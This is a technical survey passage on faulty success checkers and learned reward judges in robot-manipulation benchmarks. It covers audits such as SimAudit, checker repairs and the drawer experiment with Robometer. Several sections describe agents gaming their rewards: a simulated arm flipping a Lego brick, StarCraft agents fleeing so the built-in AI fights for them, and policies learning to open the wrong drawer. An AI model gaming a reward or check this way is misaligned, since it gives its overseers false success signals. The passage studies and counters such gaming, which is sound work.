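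One way to test a checker is to run it on an expert demonstration. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, keeps a test scene only if a scripted expert passes the checker in it. This shows that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task. It gives little evidence about whether the checker rejects half-finished attempts or accepts correct attempts that look different from the expert's. A learned policy can produce both kinds of attempt.

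Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a four-step pipeline in which a large language model looks for such cases. Their example is a RoboTwin task called "place object stand", in which the robot must put an object on a stand.

In the *read* step, the model uses only the instruction to write down what must be true of the scene for the task to be done. It then uses only the code to write down what the checker accepts. Keeping the two descriptions separate stops the model from taking its idea of the task from the checker. For this task, the checker requires only that the horizontal distance between the object and the stand is at most 3 cm and that the last command to each gripper was to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

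In the *guess* step, the model proposes up to four states on which the checker and a person would disagree, and names the line of code responsible for each. One guess for this task was that the robot could hold the object above the stand and never set it down.

In the *stage* step, the model tests the guess by writing a short program that produces the state in the unmodified simulator, using real robot motions wherever possible. Here, the program made the robot grasp a computer mouse, carry it over the stand and lift it, then commanded the gripper to open. The checker returned success on the next physics step, while the mouse was still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand.

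In the *review* step, a second model receives the instruction, pictures from several cameras and the checker's verdicts, but not the code. It keeps the case only if the pictures show a real disagreement in a state that a robot could reach or an object could come to rest in. For example, it would reject a case in which a program had placed a mouse in mid-air.

The pipeline covered 142 tasks from the benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo. The model proposed four states for every task, 568 in total, and the checker returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them. Review eliminated about two-thirds of those 183, and after removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 defects in 49 tasks. Forty of the defects were phantom successes and 21 were silent failures.

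Without the review step, a language model that only read the code would have reported many defects that no robot could encounter. On RoboTwin, 91 guesses got the predicted verdict, but 37 of them involved states that only teleportation could produce. In another 19, the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success.

Two human annotators looked at the pictures for all 61 defects and agreed with every one. They also checked 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects. These checks can't find defects that the model never proposed, and it could propose only four per task, so it is safest to treat 61 as a minimum. The search took 18 minutes and cost $0.78 per task, or about $110 for the whole audit.

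### Five causes of checker error

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Example | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | "Shake bottle": the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm, never shakes it, and passes | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | "Pick dual bottles": the robot picks up both bottles but fails because they are not at the centre of the table | 0 | 15 |
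| Proxy signal | "Place object stand": the gripper has received the command to open but still holds the mouse | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside the cup | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success | "Stack blocks three": an overhanging stack passes and is falling within 60 milliseconds | 3 | 0 |

Most of the causes produce errors in only one direction. A checker that omits a condition accepts some failures, while one that adds a condition rejects some successes. A proxy signal, which measures the thing of interest indirectly, can cause either error. RoboTwin's checkers treat a gripper as open if its last command was above 0.8 and as closed if it was below 0.2. In "place empty cup", the robot can put the cup on its coaster and move its arm away, but still fail the check while the command stays at 0.7.

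The same proxy also records successes too early, because the command to open registers before the fingers have had time to move. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the benchmark recorded a success while the robot was still holding the object. Song and colleagues let these ten runs continue with the command still in force, and each time the object ended up in the right place. However, the recorded episode looks the same whether the policy goes on to release the object or stops there and leaves the task unfinished. This could matter more for a hierarchical agent than for a benchmark, since the next skill might begin with the object still in the robot's hand.

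The benchmarks also err in different directions. RoboCasa365 has 17 phantom successes and one silent failure. Many of its tasks share the same weakness because they call the same few helper functions, which test only contact and horizontal distance. Fruit beside an overturned colander counts as in the colander, and an upside-down mug under the spout counts as ready for coffee. A faulty event detector in a subgoal automaton would cause the same problem.

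RoboDojo has the opposite imbalance, with three phantom successes and nine silent failures. All nine come from unstated requirements, most often about the orientation of an object that looks the same after a half turn. For example, a robot that places the digit 8 "upside down" fails, although nobody looking at the scene could tell. RoboTwin has 20 phantom successes and 11 silent failures. Simulated success rates can therefore be too low as well as too high.

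### Repairing the rule

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers in three steps, the first of which was to measure the physical state instead of reading the command. The repaired checker treats a gripper as holding an object when the gripper's parts exert force on the object. The simulator supplies these forces directly, but a physical robot would need sensors to measure them.

The second is to *match the conditions to the instruction*. If the instruction is to shake the bottle, the checker must test for shaking. If it is only to pick up two bottles, the checker must drop the requirement about the centre of the table.

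The third is to *require success to persist*. The checker records a success only after the repaired conditions have held for one second, so the toppling stack no longer counts.

A repair could make a checker stricter than the task's instruction, so Song and colleagues ran the repaired checkers on 1,233 expert episodes, and every episode passed. They also reused the states behind the 61 defects as tests to check that the repairs had closed each loophole.

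For the door, the third repair would require the hinge to stay past 0.3 radians for one second. This would rule out a door that springs back at once, but not one with a slow closer that takes five seconds. The option would also have to be semi-Markov, or the state would have to include a timer, because β would depend on how long the door has been open.

The second repair is harder to apply here because "open door" is such a short instruction. It doesn't mention the handle, so the checker can't require the robot to use it, and a robot that deliberately opens the door with its base would pass. A designer who objects has to change the instruction to "open the door by the handle" and add a test for handle use. "Open door" also doesn't specify whether a door that was already ajar should pass, and better measurement can't settle that.

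### How often do real policies reach these states?

SimAudit constructed its 61 defects on purpose, so they don't by themselves show that robots encounter such defects. To test whether robots do, Song and colleagues ran publicly released policies and scored each run with both the original and the repaired checker. Each policy kept running after the original checker first registered success, which gave it a chance to satisfy the repaired checker slightly later.

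The RoboTwin tests covered all 50 tasks and five policies. Between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed, depending on the policy, and every policy's success rate fell by roughly three to four percentage points. For π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, about one in ten credited successes was a phantom. The tests on RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo covered only tasks with known defects, 13 and 11 respectively, so those figures overstate the effect on each benchmark as a whole.

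The largest change was for a policy called VPP on RoboDojo, where 9.1% of verdicts changed. VPP's success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1% because the original checkers had been rejecting valid runs. The sample was small, though. The RoboDojo test used ten layouts of each task, and the percentages are consistent with 110 runs per policy, so 9.1% would be only ten runs.

The policies kept the same ranking on all three benchmarks, but some gaps changed considerably. VPP's gap to the leading RoboDojo policy shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9.

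That stability is useful for choosing between policies, but much less so for a planner about to call one particular skill. RoboTwin's simulator reports a contact point between two objects even across an air gap of up to 2 cm, and the original checker for "click bell" counted this as a press. When the check required actual touch, π0.5 lost all its credited successes because its gripper had stopped above the bell. X-VLA, another VLA, fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. So whether a credited success meant that the bell had been pressed depended on the policy, even though the task name and checker were the same.

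A skill can also do what its name says without meeting its termination condition. In "move stapler pad", the robot has to place a stapler on a mat. A policy called Evo-1 had no successes under the original checkers but succeeded in most episodes under the repaired one. It had been placing the stapler on the mat, but a few degrees off an angle that the instruction never mentions.

The number of defects with a given cause is a poor guide to how often policies benefit from it. Reading the code can reveal loopholes, but measuring how often policies benefit from them requires running the policies. On RoboTwin, only one of the 31 defects was a transient success. But successes that didn't last, such as a phone that tipped over within a second of reaching its stand, made up 50 of the 175 phantom successes that the repairs corrected across the five policies. Another 92 were presses without contact,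 all in three tasks. The gripper command was the main cause of 15 of the 31 defects, but grasps judged by that command accounted for only 15 of the 175 phantom successes.

### When corrections do change the ranking

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found the same problem while studying methods that make a VLA run faster by approximating some of its computation. On some tasks the accelerated versions scored higher than the original policy, although approximation shouldn't make a robot more skilful. Chen and colleagues plotted the objects' paths against the region each checker accepts, and watched videos when something looked odd.

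In "put bottles dustbin", an accelerated policy knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the checker recorded a success because the bottle rolled into the accepted region. Chen and colleagues then also required the gripper to have been above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered the region. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the accelerated policy's fell from 28% to 22%. In "place shoe", the checker rejected some runs that followed the instruction. The instruction was to put the shoe on the mat, but the checker also required the toe to point left, as it did in the training demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues removed that requirement, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, and it overtook the accelerated versions.

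Chen and colleagues' manual audit found 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven benchmarks. It is broader than SimAudit because it also covers scenes, physics and random seeds. SimAudit is more systematic because it covers every task in its three benchmarks and attaches a reproducible state to each defect. Song and colleagues write that the manual audit did not cover RoboDojo, but Chen and colleagues list a RoboDojo bug, a task whose instruction is to put objects in a drawer when the scene contains no such objects.

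The ranking reversals need not conflict with the stable rankings in SimAudit, because the comparisons were different. Chen and colleagues compared versions of a single policy, one task at a time, and these versions often differed by only a few points. Song and colleagues compared different policies over many tasks, where the gaps are often larger and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

In RoboCasa's "ArrangeDrinkware", the robot has to carry items from one counter to another, but a bug sometimes made the program pick the same counter for both, so the task was complete before the robot moved. When Chen and colleagues replaced those scenes, π0.5's success rate dropped from 20% to 0%. In effect, the initiation set had included states in which the goal already held, and those states accounted for all of the skill's recorded successes.

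The two audits found opposite faults in the checker for RoboTwin's "adjust bottle" task. Song and colleagues found that it does not test the bottle's orientation. Chen and colleagues found that it restricts which side of the table the bottle may end up on, although the instruction is only to grasp and lift it. Because the rule is too loose in one respect and too strict in another, moving a threshold up or down would not fix it.

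In "blocks ranking size", Chen and colleagues changed the instruction instead of the checker, adding a part of the ordering that the checker required but the instruction had left out. Changing the wording is often the better choice when the skill already exists and does something useful. If a policy reliably places shoes with the toe pointing left, renaming it "place shoe with toe to the left" makes the name more informative without changing the policy.

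Sometimes the checker tests what the label describes, but the simulation is unrealistic. In "beat block hammer", the robot must hit a block with a hammer, and RoboTwin's hammer weighed one gram. When Chen and colleagues raised its weight to 600 grams, π0.5's success rate fell from 79% to 27%. The policy had learned to swing something much lighter than a real hammer, and no rule about the final position of the hammer and block would have revealed this.

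### What happens when the checker is also the reward

The classic example of this kind of loophole comes from training. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Random exploration almost never achieves this, so they added smaller rewards for subtasks. The agent received 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

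Popov and colleagues had to define the subtask "grasp brick" as a condition on the simulator's state. They chose a height of at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That assumption was reasonable, but a brick's height depends on which part is measured. They report that in one version the reward used the wrong reference point, and the agent collected it by flipping the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

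The agent earned a fixed reward for raising the face above 3 cm. People often retell this story as if the reward grew with the face's height, an error Krakovna corrected in a reply to a reader of *Specification gaming*, as reposted on the forum LessWrong. The fixed reward also explains why the agent didn't put the upturned brick on top of the other one, which would have taken more work for the same reward.

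Some of Popov and colleagues' agents also learned a grasp that satisfied the rule but was no use for stacking. A manager that called "grasp" and then "stack" would have the same sort of problem. Other agents held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Popov and colleagues found these loopholes by watching what the agents did. With corrected rewards and helpful starting positions, the final agents stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

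The Lego agent received reward from the faulty rule thousands of times during training, so it had many chances to discover the flip. Most of the policies in the two audits had learned in other ways, chiefly by imitating demonstrations. When π0.5 stopped above the bell, it had probably just fallen short of a press like those in its demonstrations, and the checker's criterion was loose enough to count the attempt as a success. The audits therefore show that loopholes exist and that policies reach them by accident, but not how often a policy would use a loophole if doing so earned it reward.

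That question is starting to matter in practice because researchers have begun to train on these same checkers. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) trains VLAs by reinforcement learning, using RoboTwin's success condition to end each run and assign a reward of 0 or 1. The same condition also determines the score, so an error in it would affect termination, reward and score together, and the training curve would not reveal it.

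Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, also train on RoboTwin's verdicts, but they add a measure of how cleanly the robot worked. The reward for a run is

R = success + 0.2q,

where success is 0 or 1 and q, between 0 and 1, is by default higher when the robot avoids hitting objects that aren't part of the task. They report that this suppresses a shortcut that exploits the reward, and that the cleaner behaviour carried over to a real robot. The formula has a clear limit, however. A phantom success still earns at least 1, and an honest attempt that just fails earns at most 0.2. The extra term can favour a clean success over a clumsy one, but it can never rank a phantom success below an honest failure.

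There is plenty of evidence that learners find such openings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from researchers. In one, agents were learning to win small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and their rewards were rising as expected. When the researchers watched the play, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought quite competently. The agents got the outcome they were rewarded for, but not by fighting, much like a robot that gets credit for a door that the wind blew open. These are selected anecdotes, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

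If the original "click bell" checker were used as the reward, a policy would receive 1 whether it pressed the bell or stopped a centimetre above it. Stopping short is probably easier to learn, since it requires less precision, and more training would not discourage it.

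## What happens when a skill is trained against a learned judge of success?

The checker for "click bell" could read the position of every object from the simulator. A robot in a real kitchen has cameras and joint sensors, and it is hard to write a rule that turns pixels into "the drawer is open". Even in simulation, every new task needs another rule. A learned judge is a trained model that replaces these rules. It outputs a score from images of a run and the written instruction, so the same model can assess "open the middle drawer" and "pick up the cup" without new code. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, puts the cost of running one such judge on a rented graphics processor at only about $0.19 per thousand runs.

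A learned judge can do everything that a success checker does. Robometer, a judge released in 2026, outputs an estimate of progress and a probability of success. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the training recipe that Robometer's developers published with it. At each step, the agent loses one point but gets back the predicted progress, a number between 0 and 1. The run ends as soon as the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, so an option trained this way has a termination condition of 1 above that threshold and 0 otherwise. The judge's outputs therefore determine when the skill stops, whether it counts as a success and how much reward it earns. The agent does best by pushing the predicted probability of success above 0.6 quickly, by whatever means.

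### What the accuracy figures measure

RoboJev takes ten frames of a run, plus a final frame from any extra cameras, and outputs the probability that the robot carried out the instruction. Chen reports its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. This was 95.2% on 268 runs by a type of robot arm that also appeared in training. On 459 runs from laboratories and robots missing from the robot-specific training data, it was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the same model before that training. RoboJev also labelled 93.3% of 135 community videos correctly, excluding 65 others whose outcomes were too ambiguous to label. Chen looked at the test sets during development, which may have inflated the results. Chen did not use RoboJev to train a policy.

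When a policy mostly fails, a judge with 78.2% accuracy can label more failures than successes as successful. Suppose the judge recognises 78.2% of successes and 78.2% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 17.2% of its runs. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge would correctly recognise about 135 of the 172 successes, but would also label about 181 of the 828 failures as successes.

Other figures measure whether a score rises as the video proceeds. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model that has had no training as a reward. The model is given the video so far and the statement that the robot completes the instruction, and the score is the log probability of the answer "True". On 497 successful runs covering 113 tasks, the rank correlation between the order of the frames and the order of their scores was .942, compared with .858 for Robometer. Any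 score that always rose with time would get a perfect 1, whatever the video showed. Chen and colleagues warn that the measure doesn't test whether a score depends on the instruction, and they test that separately by scoring each video under other tasks' instructions.

They also used the scores to weight expert demonstrations during imitation learning. On some tasks, a real robot trained this way succeeded in up to 10 of 10 trials, compared with 7 for ordinary imitation. The robot still copies experts, so it has little chance to discover behaviour that the judge scores too highly, whereas reinforcement learning gives it that chance in every episode.

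### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested what a policy learns when a judge supplies the reward. In their main task, a simulated robot was given the instruction "open the middle drawer" for a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A run counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The simulator measured both distances, but the judges were not given these measurements.

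The robot's policy was a diffusion policy, a network that produces short sequences of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. After learning by imitation, it succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, for 40 rounds of 126 episodes each, changing only the reward. One reward was Robometer's probability of success at the end of the run. Another came from RoboReward-8B, a judge that grades runs from 1 to 5. As a control, they used the simulator's measure of completion, which is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. They evaluated every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

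| Reward in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The first and last rows each average five training runs, and the middle two average three. Successes and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures differed by 9.2 points (±3.8) between Robometer and the control. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the reward must account for the difference.

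The success rate for "open the middle drawer" rose from 17.2% to 27.4% with training, but the rate of wrong-object failures also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Wrong-object failures made up 45% of these two outcomes combined before training and 48% afterwards. The policy had become better at opening drawers but no better at picking the right one, so "open a drawer" would have been a more accurate name for the skill. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this and concluded that the original name was becoming more accurate. With the completion reward, the wrong-object share fell to about a third.

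The judge's errors also matter for termination. In a second, more restricted experiment, the network stayed fixed and training only chose which of 24 noise sequences to feed into it. In those runs, Robometer's test for success (a probability above 0.6) was met in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It was also met earlier when the robot went for the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. These robots had no manager, but a manager waiting for the skill to finish would usually have received a report of success in the wrong-drawer runs, while the middle drawer was still shut.

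Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm, using a cabinet built to match the simulation. In 120 trials for each kind of training, the imitation policy opened the wrong drawer 10 times, the completion-trained policies 12 times and the Robometer-trained policies 29 times. Success rose under both rewards. The wrong-drawer rates under the two rewards differed by 14.2 percentage points, but with so few trials the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

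Is this reward hacking? Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, π′ scores higher than π on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. Here, the true reward is success at the drawer task. Training with Robometer raised both Robometer's score and the success rate, so comparing the policy before and after training shows no sign of hacking. Comparing the Robometer-trained policies with the completion-trained ones does satisfy the definition. Over eight training runs per reward, the Robometer-trained policies scored .056 higher with Robometer but succeeded 4.5 points less often. An engineer who could train only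 with Robometer would have no completion-trained policy to compare.

### How an accurate judge can miss the difference

Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for random guessing. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the imitation policy's 512 runs, but it was 0.539, barely better than chance, when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

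The two numbers are compatible because most failures looked nothing like the wrong-object kind. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for all other failures and F for W and N together. Then

A(S, F) = λ·A(S, W) + (1 − λ)·A(S, N), where λ = |W| / (|W| + |N|).

Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object, so λ = 72/424 ≈ .17. Robometer separated successes from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of .539, and from the other failures with an AUROC of .914. Weighting these by their shares of the failures gives the overall AUROC, .17 × .539 + .83 × .914 ≈ .850. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects how well the judge recognises a robot that has made no progress. Another judge's high AUROC could hide the same weakness if the test set contains few runs in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object.

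To test whether Robometer used the word "middle" at all, Luo and colleagues rescored a larger set of stored runs with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero, so the judge does respond to the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer still averaged .747, while wrong-object failures, in which the robot had opened the top drawer, averaged .602. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. In effect, both judges had been rewarding "open a drawer", which is roughly the skill the policy learned.

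As Luo and colleagues note, Robometer had already shown that RoboReward gave high scores to runs with the wrong object, and that these scores reinforced the wrong behaviour in training. The drawer experiment adds that success can rise at the same time and hide the wrong behaviour.

### Which outcomes become more common

A judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make it more common. A standard formula from reinforcement learning shows why. Let τ be a complete run, π₀(τ) its probability under the starting policy and r(τ) the judge's score for it. Suppose that training looks for the policy π that maximises

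E_π[ r(τ) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over runs τ of the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets how strongly this term keeps π close to π₀, and is unrelated to the termination condition that is also written β.

The probabilities of all runs must add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to zero under that constraint gives

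r(τ) − β·log( π(τ)/π₀(τ) ) = constant,

and solving for π(τ) gives

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·exp( r(τ)/β ).

Training multiplies each run's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the run's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

The following example uses the real starting shares from the drawer task, with β = 0.5. The scores are invented, and every run with the same outcome gets the same score.

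| Outcome | Starting share | Invented score | Weight exp(r/0.5) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 31% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.839 | 46% |

The judge in this example correctly scores successes above wrong-object failures, but the share of wrong-object failures still rises by 9 points because most other runs score only 0.1. When β is large enough that the policy changes only a little, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all runs, which here is about 0.25. Robometer's real averages on the imitation policy's runs were .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 overall, so both outcomes were bound to become more common at first.

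If the judge does score the wrong object highest, stronger training makes the skill much worse. If the two invented scores are swapped, so that success gets 0.55 and the wrong object 0.6, success still rises to 28% at β = 0.5. With stronger training, at β = 0.02, it falls to 9%, and almost all the remaining runs open the wrong drawer. Something like this happened in the restricted experiment with 24 noise sequences. In one training run against Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same setup trained on completion ended with 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. An engineer measuring the success rate would at least have noticed the fall in this case.

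The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It can only reweight runs the starting policy already produces, while training a whole network also creates new behaviour. For the drawer policy trained on Robometer, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the actual rise averaged 10.2 points over eight runs. For a policy trained on a success classifier that had learned from simulator labels, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the real gain.

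Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 training runs in the restricted experiments, which used two tasks and two judges. They did not clearly increase in any of the six drawer runs trained against LIV, a judge that compares the final image with the instruction.

### Predicting the failure before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's runs and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could commit to predictions before training. They did this on a second task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot stacked the decoy.

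The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so a stack of the decoy replaced a stack of the target. The prediction for this task therefore depends on which of those two stacks scores higher, and the average over all runs is the wrong measure. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, position affected the score more than which cube the robot had stacked.

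Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase if a near-red decoy stood in the second position, but not if the two cubes were swapped. They also predicted no increase for a third arrangement, in which the target stood in the first position and training mixed near-red and blue decoys. All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of runs, while training on true success eliminated them. In each of the other two, including the one with the cubes swapped, training with Robometer reduced them from 18% to zero.

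The same reasoning gives a test that an engineer can use before training. The engineer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, sorts the runs into successes, wrong-object failures and others, and scores them with the judge. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The test was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full network, and seven of those predictions were made before training. The test took 120 to 512 runs, while training a policy once took 5,040. When no simulator is available, a person can sort the runs by watching videos of them.

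The test only covers failures that someone has defined. For example, a category for "opened the upper drawer" would not reveal whether the judge also overrates a robot that pulls the correct drawer off its rails.

### Putting the other drawers back

Wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so training more gently does not fix the problem. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" does not fix it either. Because the judge hardly distinguishes the two instructions, the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

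Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that the judge receives. After each run, they copied the simulator's state and returned every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. They then rendered new images and scored them with the same Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers shut, so there is no visible progress to reward. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61.

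Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on true completion. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, training on them left no wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for the original Robometer policies. Re-rendering the final state without moving anything back did not help, so the repair works because of the reset.

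Training on a cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Successful runs often nudge a neighbouring drawer by a millimetre or more.

Re-rendering needs no labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore a past state and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also covers only part of what a skill's name implies. For "open door", it would remove any credit for opening the cupboard next to the door, but a robot that rams the door would look the same as before. If the robot has to move a box out of the way first, the reset would put the box back in front of the open door, with unpredictable effects on the score.

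### Reward machines and false detections

Some agents use a separate detector for each event instead of one judge for the whole task. A reward machine is much like the subgoal automata described earlier, with a reward attached to each move between stages. For the task of fetching coffee and taking it to the office, the machine starts in stage u₀, moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee machine, and moves to the accepting stage u_A when the agent reaches the office. A labelling function identifies the events that have just happened for the machine. In a hierarchical agent, the move from u₀ to u₁ would end the skill "get coffee" and start the next one.

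Early work on reward machines assumed that this function is always correct. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it is wrong. If the detector reports coffee where there is none, a machine that treats the report as correct moves to u₁, and nothing in this task moves it back. "Get coffee" then ends as if it had succeeded, and the agent heads to the office without coffee.

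An agent could also learn to seek out false detections. Suppose a brown cupboard 5 steps away always sets off the coffee detector, the real coffee machine is 30 steps away, and the agent earns 1 for reaching u₁. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cupboard is worth about 0.95 and the coffee machine about 0.74, so an agent that maximises this reward goes to the cupboard. If most of the reward instead arrives only when somebody in the office receives coffee, the agent goes to the coffee machine, because the false detection earns little.

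Prob-IRM, a more careful method from Parac and colleagues, treats a detection as evidence and keeps a probability for each stage of the machine. Their example is a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, with a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the sensor would correctly report coffee on 198 of the 200 visits to coffee cells and wrongly report it on 106 of the 10,600 visits to other cells. A report of coffee is therefore true only 198/304 ≈ 65% of the time, so after one detection Prob-IRM gives about 65% to u₁ and 35% to u₀. The agent's policy receives these probabilities as an input. The agent is rewarded for increases in the probability of u_A, and the episode ends if the probability that the task is over, successfully or not, reaches a half.

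This makes a single false alarm less valuable, but the agent can still exploit repeated readings. If it stays in the same cell and the sensor keeps giving the same report, the update treats each repetition as fresh evidence, and the probability of u₁ rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although the agent has learned nothing new about the coffee. Li and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2024, in work on reward machines in noisy and uncertain environments. According to Parac and colleagues, Li's group solved it with a recurrent network, which can use earlier readings but required perfect labels during training. Parac and colleagues left the problem unsolved and report that it made little practical difference. Their experiments don't show an agent standing still to raise the probability, but they weren't designed to elicit that behavior.

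Tracking belief helps an agent finish its tasks. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM, which learns its machine from noisy records, with an older method that treats every detection as true. Both did well on the coffee task with perfect sensors. When only 90% or 80% of the coffee sensor's detections were true, the older method did much worse, while Prob-IRM ended up doing about as well as an agent given a correct, hand-written machine.

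With noise in all three of the task's sensors, Prob-IRM beat the hand-written machine. Small probabilities of false coffee and office detections built up in the hand-written machine until it sometimes marked the task as finished too early. So a correct description of the task was not enough to make the stopping rule reliable.

Long tasks remain difficult. When each detection had an 80% chance of being correct, agents that had to visit a sequence of places did well with up to three places, began to fail at four and mostly failed at five. If five independent detections are each right 80% of the time, all five are right in only about a third of runs, so the learner trains mostly on runs with at least one wrong detection.

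Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for example because a person is supervising. The agent uses this information to detect when its reward machine is wrong and must be replaced. If a learned judge like Robometer supplied the signal instead, opening the wrong drawer could count as reaching the goal, and the agent would learn a reward machine that matched the judge's error.

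## Does a sub-policy respond to the name it is given or to the scene?

The judges in the drawer experiment gave similar scores whichever drawer the instruction named. A sub-policy can also behave the same way whatever label it is given, and its success rate will not show this. The robot that had only practised with a closed door could pass ten thousand trials of "open door" even if the instruction had no effect on its behaviour. To detect this, an engineer has to keep the scene the same and change the instruction, a test called label substitution.

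Nearly all the direct evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs) that learned by imitation and run without a manager. They stand in for the worker in a hierarchy, and a person or a test script supplies the labels.

### How much can a label contribute?

Let v be what the robot sees at the start of a run, ℓ the instruction and a the sequence of actions in the recording. For a person who sees only the scene, the uncertainty about the instruction is the conditional entropy

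H(ℓ | v) = −Σ_v p(v) Σ_ℓ p(ℓ | v) log₂ p(ℓ | v).

This is zero if every scene always comes with the same instruction. Now let the person watch the actions too. The remaining uncertainty is H(ℓ | a, v), and the reduction is the conditional mutual information between the actions and the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v).

Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, so the reduction is at least zero. The remaining uncertainty can't be negative either, so the reduction is at most the uncertainty at the start. Therefore

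0 ≤ I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity measures how much the instruction reveals about the actions to someone who already knows the scene.

Suppose a scene comes with "open the cabinet" in 95% of recordings and "wipe the counter" in the other 5%. Then

H(ℓ | v) = 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits,

and the label can carry at most about 0.29 bits about the action. With ten equally common instructions for the same scene, the limit would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

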